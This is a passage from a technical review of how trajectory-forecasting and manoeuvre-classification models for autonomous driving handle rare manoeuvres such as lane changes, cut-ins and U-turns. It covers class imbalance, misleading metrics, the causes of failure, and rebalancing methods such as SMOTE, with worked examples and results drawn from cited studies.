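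*Words in Motion* (2024) classifies the recorded trajectories that forecasting models learn from. Stationary vehicles make up 28% of the Waymo data and 51% of Argoverse 2, both recorded in cities. Vehicles moving backward make up 4% of Waymo and 24% of Argoverse 2. The paper attributes such differences to more varied traffic in Argoverse 2, but 24% seems too high a share for reversing vehicles. Small errors in the tracked positions of parked cars would also produce the backward label, and half of the vehicles in Argoverse 2 are stationary.

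A map helps avoid some of these mistakes. In *MEAT*, Schmidt, Jordan and colleagues (2022) match each recorded vehicle to the sequence of lane segments it drove along. If the map marks one of the segments as a left turn, they label the vehicle as turning left, and if the sequence jumps to a neighbouring lane, they label it as changing lanes. The method still mislabels some cases, such as a car that swings around an obstacle and back. They applied it to two city datasets and found that the first version of Argoverse consists almost entirely of straight driving without lane changes, while Waymo's data are more varied.

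Cut-ins are harder to count than turns because the label depends on a second vehicle. The same lane change is a cut-in for a car 10 m behind and an ordinary lane change for a car 100 m behind. The label sets of Xiao and colleagues, *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* and *Words in Motion* describe only a vehicle's own path, so none has a cut-in class. When researchers do define one, it can contain very few examples, such as the eight left cut-ins in the freeway data of Deo and colleagues.

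### Infrequent, hard to predict or dangerous

Researchers call a manoeuvre "rare" when it is infrequent, but the word often also suggests that the manoeuvre is hard to predict and dangerous. In the data, these three properties do not always occur together.

Lane changes are more frequent at motorway entries and exits than on plain highway, yet they are harder to predict there. At a 3-second horizon, the model of Shi and colleagues reached a macro F1 of 0.89 on highD, which covers plain highway, and 0.85 on exiD, which covers entries and exits. They explain that a driver near a ramp may show little early sign of a lane change, then adjust the plan as gaps open and close. More examples of such drivers would not make the early signs clearer.

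Lane following is the most common manoeuvre, but it can also be the hardest to identify. Wirthmüller and colleagues tested their classifiers on equal numbers of all three manoeuvres, and measured how often a model gives a random moment of one manoeuvre a higher score for that manoeuvre than a random moment of the others. Their best classifier did so 97.8% of the time for left changes, 96.8% for right changes and 92.5% for lane following. It mostly confused lane following with lane changes, and seldom confused left changes with right ones. It tended to classify uncertain cases as lane following.

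Studies disagree on whether left or right lane changes are harder to predict. Wirthmüller and colleagues found right changes harder, and suggest that drivers often move right to leave the highway, a purpose that other drivers cannot see. Schmidt and colleagues found smaller path errors for right changes than for left ones in city data, and suggest that a move to the right usually has a predictable reason, such as an exit, while overtaking is more arbitrary. The two groups used different roads and measures, and neither tested its explanation.

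Most lane changes are not dangerous. At the moment of a lane change in highD, the average distance to each neighbouring vehicle was between 55 m and 84 m, depending on the neighbour's position. *Multi-Scenario Highway Lane-Change Intention Prediction* found that most neighbours were travelling at nearly the same speed as the vehicle changing lanes. The risk comes from a smaller group that were close and travelling at a very different speed. Some dangerous events belong to common classes. In *WOD-E2E*, the most common behaviour, "moving straight", includes hard braking and emergency swerves.

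Danger needs its own measure, and the usual one, time to collision, can mislead. In a cut-in simulated by Manzour and colleagues, the ego vehicle's lowest time to collision was 0.015 seconds without forecasts, 3.9 seconds when it braked early and 1.3 seconds when it changed lanes early. The last figure makes the lane change look more dangerous than it was, because time to collision is calculated only from motion along the road and leaves out the sideways gap that the lane change was opening.

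### What the imbalance does to accuracy and precision

A model that always predicts "no change" is right 97.6% of the time when the class ratio is 80:1:1, and 99.2% of the time when it is 250:1:1, even though it never predicts a lane change. Other models have to be judged against these baselines. The best model in *Multi-Scenario Highway Lane-Change Intention Prediction* reaches 99.1% accuracy at 3 seconds, only 1.5 points above the 97.6% baseline.

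When lane changes are rare, even a good detector can have low precision. Suppose a detector catches 95% of lane changes and raises a false alarm in 5% of the moments when the driver keeps lane. If lane keeping, left changes and right changes occur in the ratio 80:1:1, then 8,200 moments include 8,000 of lane keeping and 200 that come before a lane change. The detector catches 190 of the 200 and raises 400 false alarms, so only 190 of its 590 alarms are correct, a precision of 32%. Its accuracy is 95.0%, lower than the 97.6% of a model that never warns.

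At 250:1:1, the same 200 lane changes come with 25,000 moments of lane keeping. The detector raises 1,250 false alarms, and its precision falls to 190 out of 1,440, or 13%. On a test set with 100 cases of each manoeuvre, it raises only five false alarms, and its precision is 190 out of 195, or 97%. In general,

precision = (recall × share of changes) / (recall × share of changes + false-alarm rate × share of lane keeping)

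| Keep : left : right | Accuracy of always answering "no change" | Precision of the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 250:1:1 (highD, 1 s) | 99.2% | 13% |
| 80:1:1 (highD, 3 s) | 97.6% | 32% |
| 94:3:3 (test fleet, 5 s) | 94.0% | 55% |
| 8:1:1 (exiD, upper figure) | 80.0% | 83% |
| 2:1:1 (exiD, lower figure) | 50.0% | 95% |
| 1:1:1 (equal classes) | 33.3% | 97% |

To make even half of its alarms correct at 250:1:1, the detector would need a false-alarm rate below 0.8%. These figures count individual frames, but false alarms cluster in time. At 25 frames a second, a car that wobbles within its lane for one second can produce 25 false alarms in the data but only one unnecessary reaction by the ego vehicle.

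Many studies balance the classes before testing, so their scores belong near the bottom of the table. Wirthmüller and colleagues show how balancing can also harm a system that uses the classifier's probabilities uncorrected. They trained classifiers on equal numbers of the three manoeuvres and used the probabilities to forecast each vehicle's sideways position in ordinary traffic. They scored the forecasts by average log-likelihood, which is higher when a forecast puts more probability where the vehicle ended up. With one classifier, a small neural network, the score was −7.90, worse than the −7.76 of a forecast that used no classifier. Multiplying the probabilities by the manoeuvres' real frequencies of 94%, 3% and 3% raised it to −7.61, so this classifier improved the forecast only after a correction for how often drivers change lanes.

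### Scoring by time left before the lane change

A single recall figure combines forecasts made just before the crossing, when the car is visibly moving over, with harder forecasts made several seconds earlier. In *Early Lane Change Prediction for Automated Driving Systems*, Mozaffari, Arnold and colleagues (2021) used 2 seconds of history to forecast lane changes by the vehicles in highD up to 5.2 seconds ahead, and calculated recall for each amount of time left before the vehicle's centre crossed the marking. Their network caught nearly all lane changes with less than 1.5 seconds left, but only 60% with 5.2 seconds left. Its overall recall was 85%, close to the 86% average we would expect if recall fell in a straight line between those two points.

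In one example, a car is following a slower vehicle and has not yet moved sideways. The network already predicts a left change with 97% probability 5.2 seconds before the lane change, so the slower vehicle is probably the cue. In another example, a truck has nearly finished overtaking and is about to move back to the right. The predicted probability of a right change rises from 48% at 5.2 seconds before the lane change to 85% at 3.2 seconds and 100% at 1.2 seconds.

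Mozaffari and colleagues also report two times for each lane change, both used earlier by Wirthmüller and colleagues. The first prediction time is how long before the crossing the model first forecasts the change correctly. The robust prediction time is how long before the crossing its forecast becomes correct and stays correct. If a model forecasts a left change 4.8 seconds before the crossing, switches back to "keep" at 4.0 seconds and forecasts "left" without interruption from 3.1 seconds onwards, its first prediction time is 4.8 seconds and its robust prediction time is 3.1 seconds. A planner that braked at the first forecast would release the brake at 4.0 seconds and brake again at 3.1, so the robust prediction time is more useful. The network's average first and robust prediction times were 4.75 and 3.96 seconds.

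If false alarms are ignored, a model that always forecasts a left change gets a perfect prediction time for every left change. Before measuring prediction times, Wirthmüller and colleagues therefore set the threshold for each direction so that fewer than 1% of the other moments triggered an alarm. On average, their best classifier first predicted left changes 3.8 seconds ahead and predicted them consistently from 3.1 seconds ahead. Mozaffari and colleagues set no such limit, so their longer times do not prove that their network is better.

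Mozaffari and colleagues' network had an accuracy of 83% and a recall of 85% on a test set in which a third of the cases were lane keeping, so it must have raised false alarms in about 21% of the lane-keeping cases. Its precision on that test set was 85%, but the same rates would give a precision of about 20% in traffic with the test fleet's mix of 94:3:3. This is a rough estimate, since the lane-keeping cases in the test may be harder or easier than ordinary driving.

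Newer studies also measure earliness, but in different ways. Asamoah and colleagues score their forecasts at fixed moments before the crossing. Kılınç and colleagues measure how often a forecast flips and whether the model keeps to its answer. Many others vary only the horizon. Shi and colleagues, for example, report a macro F1 on highD that falls from 0.95 at 1 second to 0.93 at 2 and 0.89 at 3. The 0.89 does not mean that the model performs that well with 3 seconds left, because a 3-second horizon also includes easier cases with only half a second to go.

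Computing time also shortens the warning. Abouras and Elias's network took about 1 second to produce a forecast, and they conclude that the version forecasting 1 second ahead is useless in practice. That delay is specific to their set-up, since the filter of Kılınç and colleagues runs in milliseconds.

### Why an average over several paths hides rare manoeuvres

Models that output several possible paths need another kind of score. Researchers usually take the path that came closest to what the driver did and ignore the rest. If ŷ is a predicted position, y the true one, *k* the mode and T the last of the predicted time steps, the two standard measures are

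minADE = smallest over *k* of the average distance between ŷ and y over all time steps

minFDE = smallest over *k* of the distance between ŷ and y at time T

The names stand for minimum average displacement error and minimum final displacement error. The number of modes is often six. Unlike the error of a single path, the error of the best of six does not penalise a model for predicting a sensible alternative that the driver did not take.

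However, the minimum error ignores the probability a model gives each path. Suppose a driver moves left, and two models each predict a path that matches the move exactly, one with a probability of 90% and the other with 2%. Both score zero error, but a planner that ignores unlikely paths would have been ready for the lane change only with the first model.

Averaging over all cases therefore hides errors on rare manoeuvres. A model that never outputs a lane-change path misses by about 3.5 m, the width of a lane, whenever a driver changes lanes. At a ratio of 80:1:1, lane changes make up 2.4% of cases, so never predicting them adds only about 0.09 m to the average minFDE. A slightly better forecast of speed could offset that.

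Schmidt and colleagues broke down the error of three forecasting models by manoeuvre. Each model received 2 seconds of a surrounding road user's movement from Argoverse and predicted six possible paths for the next 3 seconds. Two of the models, LaneGCN and DenseTNT, also used a map. The table shows minFDE in metres.

| Manoeuvre | LaneGCN | DenseTNT | CRAT-Pred (no map) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going straight | 0.92 | 0.93 | 1.21 |
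| Turning left | 1.42 | 1.35 | 2.09 |
| Turning right | 1.60 | 1.51 | 2.51 |
| Following the lane | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.41 |
| Changing lane to the left | 1.83 | 1.82 | 2.17 |
| Changing lane to the right | 1.50 | 1.50 | 2.09 |

LaneGCN's error was about 80% larger for left lane changes than for following the lane. On Waymo's more varied data, it was 44% larger. On Argoverse, errors were larger for right turns than for left turns, although right turns should be easier where people drive on the right because they cross no oncoming traffic. Schmidt and colleagues suspect this is because the training data contains fewer right turns, but they did not test that explanation.

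Wirthmüller and colleagues found a sharper contrast in a similar breakdown. Their median sideways error 5 seconds ahead was about 0.2 m over all traffic. It was 0.19 m for lane following, 1.25 m for left changes and 1.80 m for right changes. Because lane following made up 94% of the cases, the overall median reflects almost nothing of the error on lane changes.

One remedy is to score each manoeuvre separately and average those scores, instead of averaging over all cases. Xiao and colleagues did this for a planner that drives the ego vehicle in simulation, a different task from forecasting neighbouring vehicles but one with the same problem. Their arrival rate is the share of episodes in which the vehicle safely covers most of its route. A simulated vehicle that never moves scores 26.3%, because it counts as arriving in the quarter of episodes where the real vehicle stood still. When each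 of their five kinds of episode counts equally, U-turns make up a fifth of the score instead of a hundredth, and the motionless vehicle's score falls to 20.3%, just above the 20% it earns from the one kind it gets right.

### Tests on other roads

A good score on one set of roads may not carry over to another. De Cristofaro, Lex and colleagues (2025), in *Lane Change Intention Prediction of two distinct Populations*, trained the same transformer on exiD and on drone recordings from Hong Kong motorways. From 1 second of motion, the model predicted whether a vehicle would change lanes within the next 4 seconds. They mirrored the recordings from Hong Kong, where people drive on the left, and gave both datasets the same number of samples. Lane keeping made up half of the cases, so a model that always predicts "no change" would score 50%.

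| Trained on | Accuracy on exiD | Accuracy on Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
| exiD | 85.4% | 71.9% |
| Hong Kong | 82.0% | 75.6% |
| Both | 86.3% | 76.0% |

De Cristofaro and colleagues highlight the drop from 85.4% to 71.9% when a model trained on German traffic is tested on Hong Kong traffic. A model trained in Hong Kong gets only 75.6% there, so about 10 of the 13.5 points reflect a harder test and about 4 reflect training in a different place. When tested in Germany, the model trained in Hong Kong also scores between 3 and 4 points lower than the one trained in Germany.

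German traffic was faster on average, so a repeat of the test used only samples between 20 and 30 m/s. On Hong Kong data, the model trained in Germany then scored less than 1 point below the local model (71.6% against 72.4%), but on German data the model trained in Hong Kong scored about 7 points below the local one (79.5% against 86.8%). Moving a model to the other country therefore seems to lower its score modestly, but by different amounts in each direction. It is unclear why manoeuvres in Hong Kong are harder to predict. The drivers may be less predictable, or the transformer may suit German roads better because its design came from earlier work on highD.

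Training on both datasets gave the best accuracy on each, but the gain was less than 1 point. The combined training set was also twice as large, so the extra data could explain the gain as easily as the mix of countries.

Abouras and Elias compared prediction on plain highway with prediction at entries and exits. They trained a separate network of the same design for each type of road, so their results show how hard prediction is on each type, but not how a network trained on plain highway performs at a ramp. They balanced the classes for both training and testing.

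| Accuracy at horizon | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain highway (highD) | 97.8% | 98.4% | 97.4% | 94.6% |
| Entries and exits (exiD) | 82.8% | 82.3% | 78.1% | 76.9% |

They also split the task between two networks, one predicting whether a vehicle would change lanes and the other predicting the direction. On plain highway, the second network almost never got the direction wrong. Direction was harder to predict at ramps, where the network was right 96.7% of the time at 1 second but only 82.2% at 4 seconds.

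The difference of 15 to 19 points between the two types of road is much larger than the one Shi and colleagues found, where macro F1 at ramps was 0.01 lower at 1 second and 0.03 lower at 3 seconds. The two studies use different metrics, but their different inputs probably explain more of the discrepancy. Abouras and Elias gave their network only five frames, a fifth of a second, following earlier work on ordinary highway driving. *Multi-Scenario Highway Lane-Change Intention Prediction* did best with 1 second of history on highD and 6 seconds on exiD. A window long enough for a straight road may be too short at a ramp, where a driver can spend several seconds adjusting speed to fit a gap in traffic.

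## Why does a model fail on manoeuvres it has seldom seen?

A forecasting model can miss a rare manoeuvre because of imbalance, scarcity or ambiguity. Imbalance means that one manoeuvre is much less common than another in the data, as when there are 80 moments of lane keeping for every moment before a left change. Scarcity means that the data contain few examples in total, such as the eight left cut-ins in the freeway data of Deo and colleagues. A dataset with ten lane changes among 1,000 moments is as imbalanced as one with 10,000 among a million, but lane changes are scarce only in the first. Ambiguity means that drivers who are about to do different things still move alike. Rare manoeuvres often have all three problems, so the most useful studies remove one and measure the errors that remain.

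### The odds against a rare manoeuvre

Imbalance limits even a model that has learned everything the data can teach. Bayes' rule gives the odds of a left change after the model has received some evidence, such as a drift to the left:

P(left | evidence) / P(keep | evidence) = [P(evidence | left) / P(evidence | keep)] × [P(left) / P(keep)]

The result is called the posterior odds. The first bracket, the likelihood ratio, is how often the evidence occurs before a left change divided by how often it occurs during lane keeping. The second bracket is the prior odds, which depend only on how common the two manoeuvres are. In highD, with a 3-second horizon, the prior odds are 1 to 80. A cue therefore has to be more than 80 times as likely before a left change as during lane keeping to make the left change the more likely outcome.

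Suppose a car drifts slightly left in 60% of the moments before a left lane change and in 2% of the moments of lane keeping. The drift is a strong cue, with a likelihood ratio of 30. But in a dataset with 8,000 moments of lane keeping and 100 moments before a left change, it appears in 160 of the first group and 60 of the second, so a drifting car has a 27% chance (60 in 220) of changing lanes. A model that predicts a lane change in all 220 cases makes 160 mistakes, while one that predicts lane keeping makes 60. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, lane keeping is the correct prediction, even though it misses all 60 lane changes.

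On the road, the two mistakes are rarely equally serious. If missing a lane change is ten times as bad as a false alarm, "keep" carries a penalty of 600 units and "left" a penalty of 160, so "left" becomes the better answer. The likelihood ratio that justifies an alarm falls from 80 to 8. Shi and colleagues built a penalty of this kind into their model's final decision. The probability is also more useful to a planner than the label, because a 27% chance of a lane change is 22 times the base rate of 1.2%, and the label "keep" leaves out that information.

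The prior matters more when the evidence is more ambiguous. *A meta-algorithm for classification using random recursive tree ensembles* (2020), a particle physics study, illustrates this with a single measurement that follows a bell curve in each of two classes. A change in the prior moves the best dividing line between the classes much further when the curves overlap heavily than when they are well separated. The table applies this idea to lane changes, giving the dividing line that produces the fewest errors, in standard deviations from the lane-keeping average.

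| Distance between the two averages | Best line, equal classes | Best line, 80 to 1 | Lane changes caught, equal classes | Lane changes caught, 80 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 2.0 | 3.1 | 98% | 82% |
| 1 standard deviation | 0.5 | 4.9 | 69% | 0.005% |

With clear evidence, the 80 to 1 ratio lowers recall by 16 points. With ambiguous evidence, the most accurate rule almost never predicts a lane change. Moving the line back to 0.5 would restore recall to 69%, but it would raise a false alarm in 31% of lane-keeping moments. At 80 to 1, fewer than 3% of alarms would then be correct.

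A designer can separate the evidence from the prior by dividing a classifier's probability for each manoeuvre by that manoeuvre's share of the training data. In the drift example, the ratio of 27%/1.2% to 73%/98.8% is 30, the original likelihood ratio. Kılınç and colleagues use this step to feed their tree-based classifier's output into the Bayesian filter.

### Common cases dominate early training

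Imbalance also affects how a network learns. *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance* (2022) writes the average training penalty as a sum with one term per class. Each term is the total penalty on that class's examples divided by the size of the whole dataset, so a class with few examples contributes little unless the penalty on each of them is large.

An untrained lane-change classifier gives each of the three manoeuvres a probability of about one third. If the training data contain 80 examples of lane keeping for every left change and every right change, a batch of 82 examples in that ratio contains 81 that are not left changes. Each of these lowers the score for "left" in proportion to the probability the network gave it. The total downward push is 81 × 1/3 = 27, while the one left change pushes the score up by 2/3. Until the network can tell the examples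 apart, the score for "left" falls for all of them, including the left change.

The pushes balance once the network gives "left" a probability of 1 in 82 for every example. By then the penalty on a left change has risen from 1.10 to 4.41, and the network labels everything as lane keeping. The two lane changes now account for about 80% of the total penalty in the batch, so lane keeping no longer dominates it. To improve further, the network has to find features that distinguish the rare examples.

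Experiments show the same sequence. In *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics* (2026), the penalty on the rare class usually rose before it fell, and the share of rare training examples that the networks recognised dropped to 0% before recovering. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026), a network trained on images of handwritten digits, with two common and two rare classes, began to gain accuracy on the rare classes only after 100 training steps. When the rare examples carried more weight, their penalty fell along with that of the common ones. In these small tests imbalance mostly delayed learning, so it does the most damage when training stops early.

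Path forecasting has a long-tail problem similar to the one in classification. Makansi, Çiçek and colleagues (2021) published the first analysis of this problem for road users, *On Exposing the Challenging Long Tail in Future Prediction of Traffic Actors*. They ranked cases by the error of a Kalman filter, a simple method that here extends the current motion in a straight line. Most cases were easy by this measure. On nuScenes, a strong forecasting network had an average minFDE of 0.32 m over all cases and 1.02 m on the hardest 1%.

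To find out why some cases were hard to forecast, one study plotted a network's internal description of each case in a crowded pedestrian scene as a point on a two-dimensional map. The hard cases were scattered among easy ones. One involved people walking in groups, and the network placed it next to easy cases that looked similar in other respects. Its forecast resembled the forecasts for those neighbours and left out the interaction that made the case hard. Another case with the same kind of interaction was elsewhere on the map, so training on one did not help the network forecast the other.

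Makansi and colleagues then added a second training penalty that pulls cases of similar difficulty together. On nuScenes, the error on the hardest 1% fell from 1.02 m to 0.85 m, and the average error fell from 0.32 m to 0.30 m. The training data stayed the same, so at least part of the original error came from using the data poorly. The error on the hardest cases was still nearly three times the average.

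Park, Surana and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Active Learning for Long-tail Trajectory Prediction via Controllable Diffusion Model*, compared the benefit of better training on familiar and new cases. They repeatedly picked out the scenes that a forecaster called QCNet predicted badly, generated variations of them, and continued training without changing the network's design. The errors below are minADE over six paths, in metres, on Waymo's data.

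| Measure | Training scenes: before | Training scenes: after | New scenes: ordinary training | New scenes: this method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error on the 1% of cases that the original model found hardest | 7.38 | 2.29 | 4.81 | 3.43 |
| Error exceeded by one case in 1,000 | 10.04 | 3.02 | 8.42 | 6.05 |

The top row overstates any retrained model's improvement, because the original model's failures define the hardest 1%. The bottom row avoids this by using the worst errors of whichever model is being tested, and the result is almost the same. The error fell by about 70% on training scenes and about 28% on new ones.

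Park and colleagues conclude that existing networks have enough capacity for rare cases but that ordinary training leaves it unused. The 28% gain on new scenes partly supports this. The 70% gain on training scenes is weaker evidence, because a large network can memorise how a particular scene ended without learning anything that applies elsewhere. The gap between the two gains suggests that much of the improvement came from memorisation.

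### Too few examples to cover the variety

A few examples cannot represent every form a manoeuvre takes. Suppose one left cut-in in ten happens in heavy rain. A training set of eight left cut-ins then has a 43% chance of containing none in the rain, while a set of 50 has a 0.5% chance. A network may also learn coincidences from a small sample. If it can compute 1,000 irrelevant features, each present in half of all scenes, such as a lorry in the far lane, about four of them will be present in all eight cut-ins by chance, and the network may learn to treat them as cues. With 50 cut-ins, there would almost certainly be no irrelevant feature present in all of them.

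The networks in *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics* eventually recognised 100% of the rare examples in the training data, but this did not carry over to test data, which suggests that they had memorised those examples. Repeating the same examples does not add variety. When Makansi and colleagues showed the network hard cases more often, its error on the hardest 1% of nuScenes cases rose from 1.02 m to 1.33 m.

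*A Characterization of the Combined Effects of Overlap and Imbalance* (2011) tested imbalance separately from scarcity, using support vector machines, an older kind of classifier that draws a boundary between two classes. With a large training set, imbalance alone had very little effect unless it was extreme. Performance suffered when the training set was small, which the study attributes to having too few rare examples to show how the class is distributed. Neural networks may respond differently, but the result is a reason not to blame a poor score on the class ratio alone.

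*Fine-Grained Ego-Vehicle Action Recognition from Driving Video* (Bao, Zhao and Li, 2026) introduces EgoManeuver, a benchmark built from seven public datasets. It contains 86,624 video segments, or 190.8 hours, from 26 countries. Each segment has one of 16 lateral labels, such as a turn or a lane change, unless the vehicle is stationary, and nearly all have one of six longitudinal labels, such as stopping or accelerating. The labels describe the recording vehicle, not its neighbours, and the model receives video of the whole manoeuvre, so the task is recognition rather than prediction. An audit found 268 of 271 lateral labels in the test set correct, so labelling mistakes explain few of the recognition errors.

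The table lists results for DenseEgo, the paper's own model, which builds on a network pretrained on unlabelled video. Average precision (AP) comes from ranking all test segments by the probability the model gives to one action. It is 100 if every true example of that action ranks above all other segments.

| Lateral action of the recording vehicle | Training segments | Test segments | AP |
|---|---|---|---|
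| Lane keeping, straight | 35,596 | 6,382 | 99.9 |
| Left turn | 4,195 | 412 | 99.6 |
| Right turn | 3,821 | 462 | 99.7 |
| U-turn | 2,727 | 18 | 89.6 |
| Lane keeping, curve | 1,078 | 100 | 82.2 |
| Left lane change | 790 | 123 | 91.4 |
| Right lane change | 732 | 117 | 88.0 |
| Left branch | 219 | 44 | 93.3 |
| Right branch | 88 | 32 | 48.8 |
| Left merge | 83 | 17 | 44.9 |
| Pull over to the roadside | 68 | 5 | 81.8 |
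| Left nudge around an obstacle | 48 | 11 | 32.0 |
| Left lane borrowing | 42 | 25 | 60.2 |
| Right merge | 34 | 8 | 38.1 |
| Pull out from the roadside | 18 | 6 | 35.9 |
| Right nudge around an obstacle | 8 | 1 | 0.3 |

Every action with more than 200 training segments had an AP above 80. Actions with fewer than 100 segments had APs from 0.3 to 81.8. Among the longitudinal labels, accelerating, decelerating and cruising each had more than 9,000 training segments and an AP of about 97, while stopping had 156 segments and an AP of 45.9.

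DenseEgo's training drew the classes in balanced proportions, so the low scores are not simply a result of common actions dominating the penalty. Left and right branches are useful to compare because they are the same manoeuvre mirrored. The model scored 93.3 on left branches, which had 219 training examples, and 48.8 on right branches, which had 88. The six other types of video model that Bao and colleagues tested also did much better on left branches. Scarcity is a plausible reason, although exits on the right may also be harder to tell apart from lane changes than turning lanes on the left are.

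Several of these scores are imprecise. The result for right nudges depends on a single test segment, and the 81.8 for pulling over depends on five. AP also tends to be lower for actions with few test examples, because a few false alarms can outnumber the true cases.

A manoeuvre that is rare on the road need not be scarce in training data. U-turns were only about 1% of the Waymo episodes that Xiao and colleagues counted, but one dataset supplied EgoManeuver with 2,585 of them. That dataset contributed nothing to the test set, so the model learned about U-turns mostly from recordings made elsewhere. By contrast, all the merges in both training and testing come from HDD, a dataset recorded in the San Francisco Bay Area. This test therefore cannot show whether the model has learned something peculiar to merging lanes in that region.

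### When the motion does not yet reveal the manoeuvre

Several seconds before a lane change, a driver who will change lanes may move exactly like one who will not, and balancing the dataset cannot separate the two. Kılınç and colleagues trained and tested on balanced data, so the 80 to 1 ratio cannot explain the errors that remained. At a 4-second horizon, their best model recognised 98.3% of lane keeping, 94.4% of left changes and 90.8% of right changes. Almost 99% of its lane-change forecasts were correct, compared with 87.6% of its "keep" forecasts, so its typical error was to classify a coming lane change as lane keeping.

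People also have difficulty predicting lane changes. In *The PREVENTION Challenge* (Quintanar, Izquierdo and colleagues, 2020), 72 participants watched motorway video recorded from a moving car, with a red box around one surrounding vehicle. Each person watched 30 clips, 10 each of left changes, right changes and lane keeping, and pressed a key when they noticed that a lane change was coming. On average, they pressed it 1.2 seconds after the driver had switched on the indicator or begun to move over, and 1.7 seconds before the middle of the vehicle's rear crossed the lane marking.

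Participants made 1.85 errors on average in the lane-keeping clips, three times as many as in either the left-change or the right-change clips. Most of these errors came from small movements within the lane. People who waited longer were more accurate, by about 7 percentage points for each extra second. Imbalance does not explain these errors, since the three kinds of clip were equally common. Quintanar and colleagues had removed lane changes that were unclear to a human viewer, so ordinary traffic is probably harder to predict. The participants were mostly young, and about a fifth had no driving licence, so experienced drivers might do somewhat better.

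Some of the ambiguity comes from drivers. *A Survey on Data-Driven Modeling of Human Drivers' Lane-Changing Decisions* (2025) points out that drivers behave differently even in similar situations. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) notes that a driver can also carry out the same plan differently from one occasion to the next because of a distraction or a momentary lapse.

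Sudden manoeuvres are similarly ambiguous because the recorded motion contains little or no sign of them. In nuScenes examples from *SAIL* (2026), a study of long-tail forecasting, the comparison models reacted late to hard braking and predicted paths that ran past the point where the vehicle stopped. The forecaster in *Differentiable Semantic Meta-Learning Framework for Long-Tail Motion Forecasting in Autonomous Driving* (2025) predicted forward motion for a vehicle that unexpectedly reversed on a two-way road. The study attributes the error to conflicting cues in the scene. But reversing is also very rare, so the prior or a lack of examples could have caused the error instead, and one case is not enough to identify the cause.

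### Same motion, different manoeuvre

Some manoeuvres look alike even after they are complete, because only the road distinguishes them. In EgoManeuver, a lane change takes the vehicle into a neighbouring lane that continues alongside. A branch takes it into a lane that splits off, such as an exit. A merge takes it out of a lane that ends or onto another road. The sideways movement can be the same in all three. Similarly, a nudge moves the vehicle around an obstacle within its own lane, while lane borrowing briefly uses the neighbouring or oncoming lane.

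DenseEgo classed 34% of right branches as right lane changes and 44% of left lane borrowings as left nudges. When Bao and colleagues grouped nudges and lane borrowing into one obstacle class, its average precision was 78.7, compared with 32.0 for left nudges and 60.2 for left lane borrowing. The model often recognised that the vehicle was avoiding something but failed to tell whether it had left its lane.

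Their labelling work shows that a vehicle's motion alone often does not identify its manoeuvre. They first separated nudges from lane borrowing by whether the vehicle moved more than 1.5 m sideways, then reviewed the clips by eye. Fourteen of the 27 test clips that the rule had labelled as nudges turned out to be lane borrowing. For recordings without a map, they could not reliably use sideways movement to distinguish lane changes, obstacle avoidance and roadside manoeuvres from bends in the road, so they left those movements unlabelled.

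This confusion differs from the early ambiguity of a lane change because the missing information already exists when the model makes its decision. Lane markings are visible in the video, and a map records which lanes end or split. Although EgoManeuver did not test this, the problem may be worse for surrounding vehicles than for the recording vehicle, because the model has to estimate another car's position relative to markings that the car may hide.

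### Which of these failures more data would cure

Statisticians call uncertainty from lack of knowledge epistemic and uncertainty in the events themselves aleatoric. *JUCAL* (2026), a study of uncertainty in classifiers, explains that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as training data grows. Aleatoric uncertainty, which includes overlap between classes, does not shrink with more data of the same kind, but measuring something new can reduce it. This distinction suggests which of the causes of failure above more training data should reduce.

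| Cause of failure | More recordings of ordinary traffic | More examples of the rare manoeuvre only | New kinds of input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low prior odds | no, the ratio stays the same | no, the ratio on the road stays the same | yes, if they give stronger cues |
| Common cases dominate training | partly, through longer training | yes | little |
| Too few examples | yes, but slowly | yes, if they are varied | little |
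| Motion does not yet reveal the manoeuvre | no | no | yes, if the driver has given a sign |
| Same motion, different relation to the road | partly, if the input includes the lanes | partly, if the input includes the lanes | yes, such as a map |

Indicator lights are the obvious input to add when a vehicle's early motion is ambiguous. In the clips Quintanar and colleagues selected, drivers signalled in 510 of 615 lane changes. A model that detects the signal would have an earlier cue in many of those cases, but no such cue in the other 105.

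More data addresses scarcity more directly than it addresses the other causes, but ordinary driving supplies rare examples slowly. HDD's 104 hours yielded 46 right merges. At that rate, collecting 790 right merges, the number of left lane changes in EgoManeuver's training set, would take about 1,800 hours of similar driving. It would also add roughly 17 times as much ordinary driving as HDD already contains.

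## How much do rebalanced data and weighted losses help?

A developer can counter class imbalance by rebalancing the training data or by giving errors on rare manoeuvres more weight in the loss. Another option is to leave the training unchanged and lower the probability threshold for predicting a lane change. Each method makes the model predict lane changes more often, which tends to increase both recall and false alarms. The harder test is whether the model also gets better at distinguishing an upcoming lane change from ordinary driving.

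### Changing the training examples

Undersampling balances the data by dropping common examples. Given 8,000 moments of lane keeping and 100 before each kind of lane change, it keeps 100 of each and discards almost 99% of the lane keeping. The discarded moments include most of the wobbles and brief drifts that a model has to learn to ignore.

Oversampling repeats the rare examples, here 80 times each. Balanced batches have a similar effect without storing copies. A program picks a manoeuvre at random with equal odds, then an example of it, so a batch of 90 contains about 30 examples of each manoeuvre. Either way, the model trains repeatedly on the same 100 left changes and may memorise them.

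SMOTE (synthetic minority over-sampling technique) creates new rare examples instead. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, describe the rule. It takes a rare example *x*, picks one of its five nearest neighbours *x′* from the same class, and places a new example at a random point between them:

new example = *x* + λ × (*x′* − *x*), with λ drawn at random between 0 and 1

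Interpolating between two examples can produce one that is physically impossible. Suppose one driver changes lanes 20 m behind a car while closing at 10 m/s, a time to collision of 2 seconds, and another does so 60 m behind while closing at 2 m/s, a time to collision of 30 seconds. The example halfway between them has a gap of 40 m, a closing speed of 6 m/s and a time to collision of 16 seconds, but covering 40 m at 6 m/s takes 6.7 seconds. *Tipping the Balance* (2026), a study of clinical risk models, raises the same objection to interpolated laboratory values.

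Published results overstate how much these methods help. In the papers that Intharah and colleagues audited, new variants of SMOTE beat the original in 79% of the comparisons that had a winner, but most of those comparisons came from the variants' own inventors. Independent studies found smaller gains when the classifier was strong and its threshold well chosen. Intharah and colleagues also estimate that 37% of applications resample the data before splitting it into training and test sets. A synthetic training example can then lie between two test examples, which makes the test too easy.

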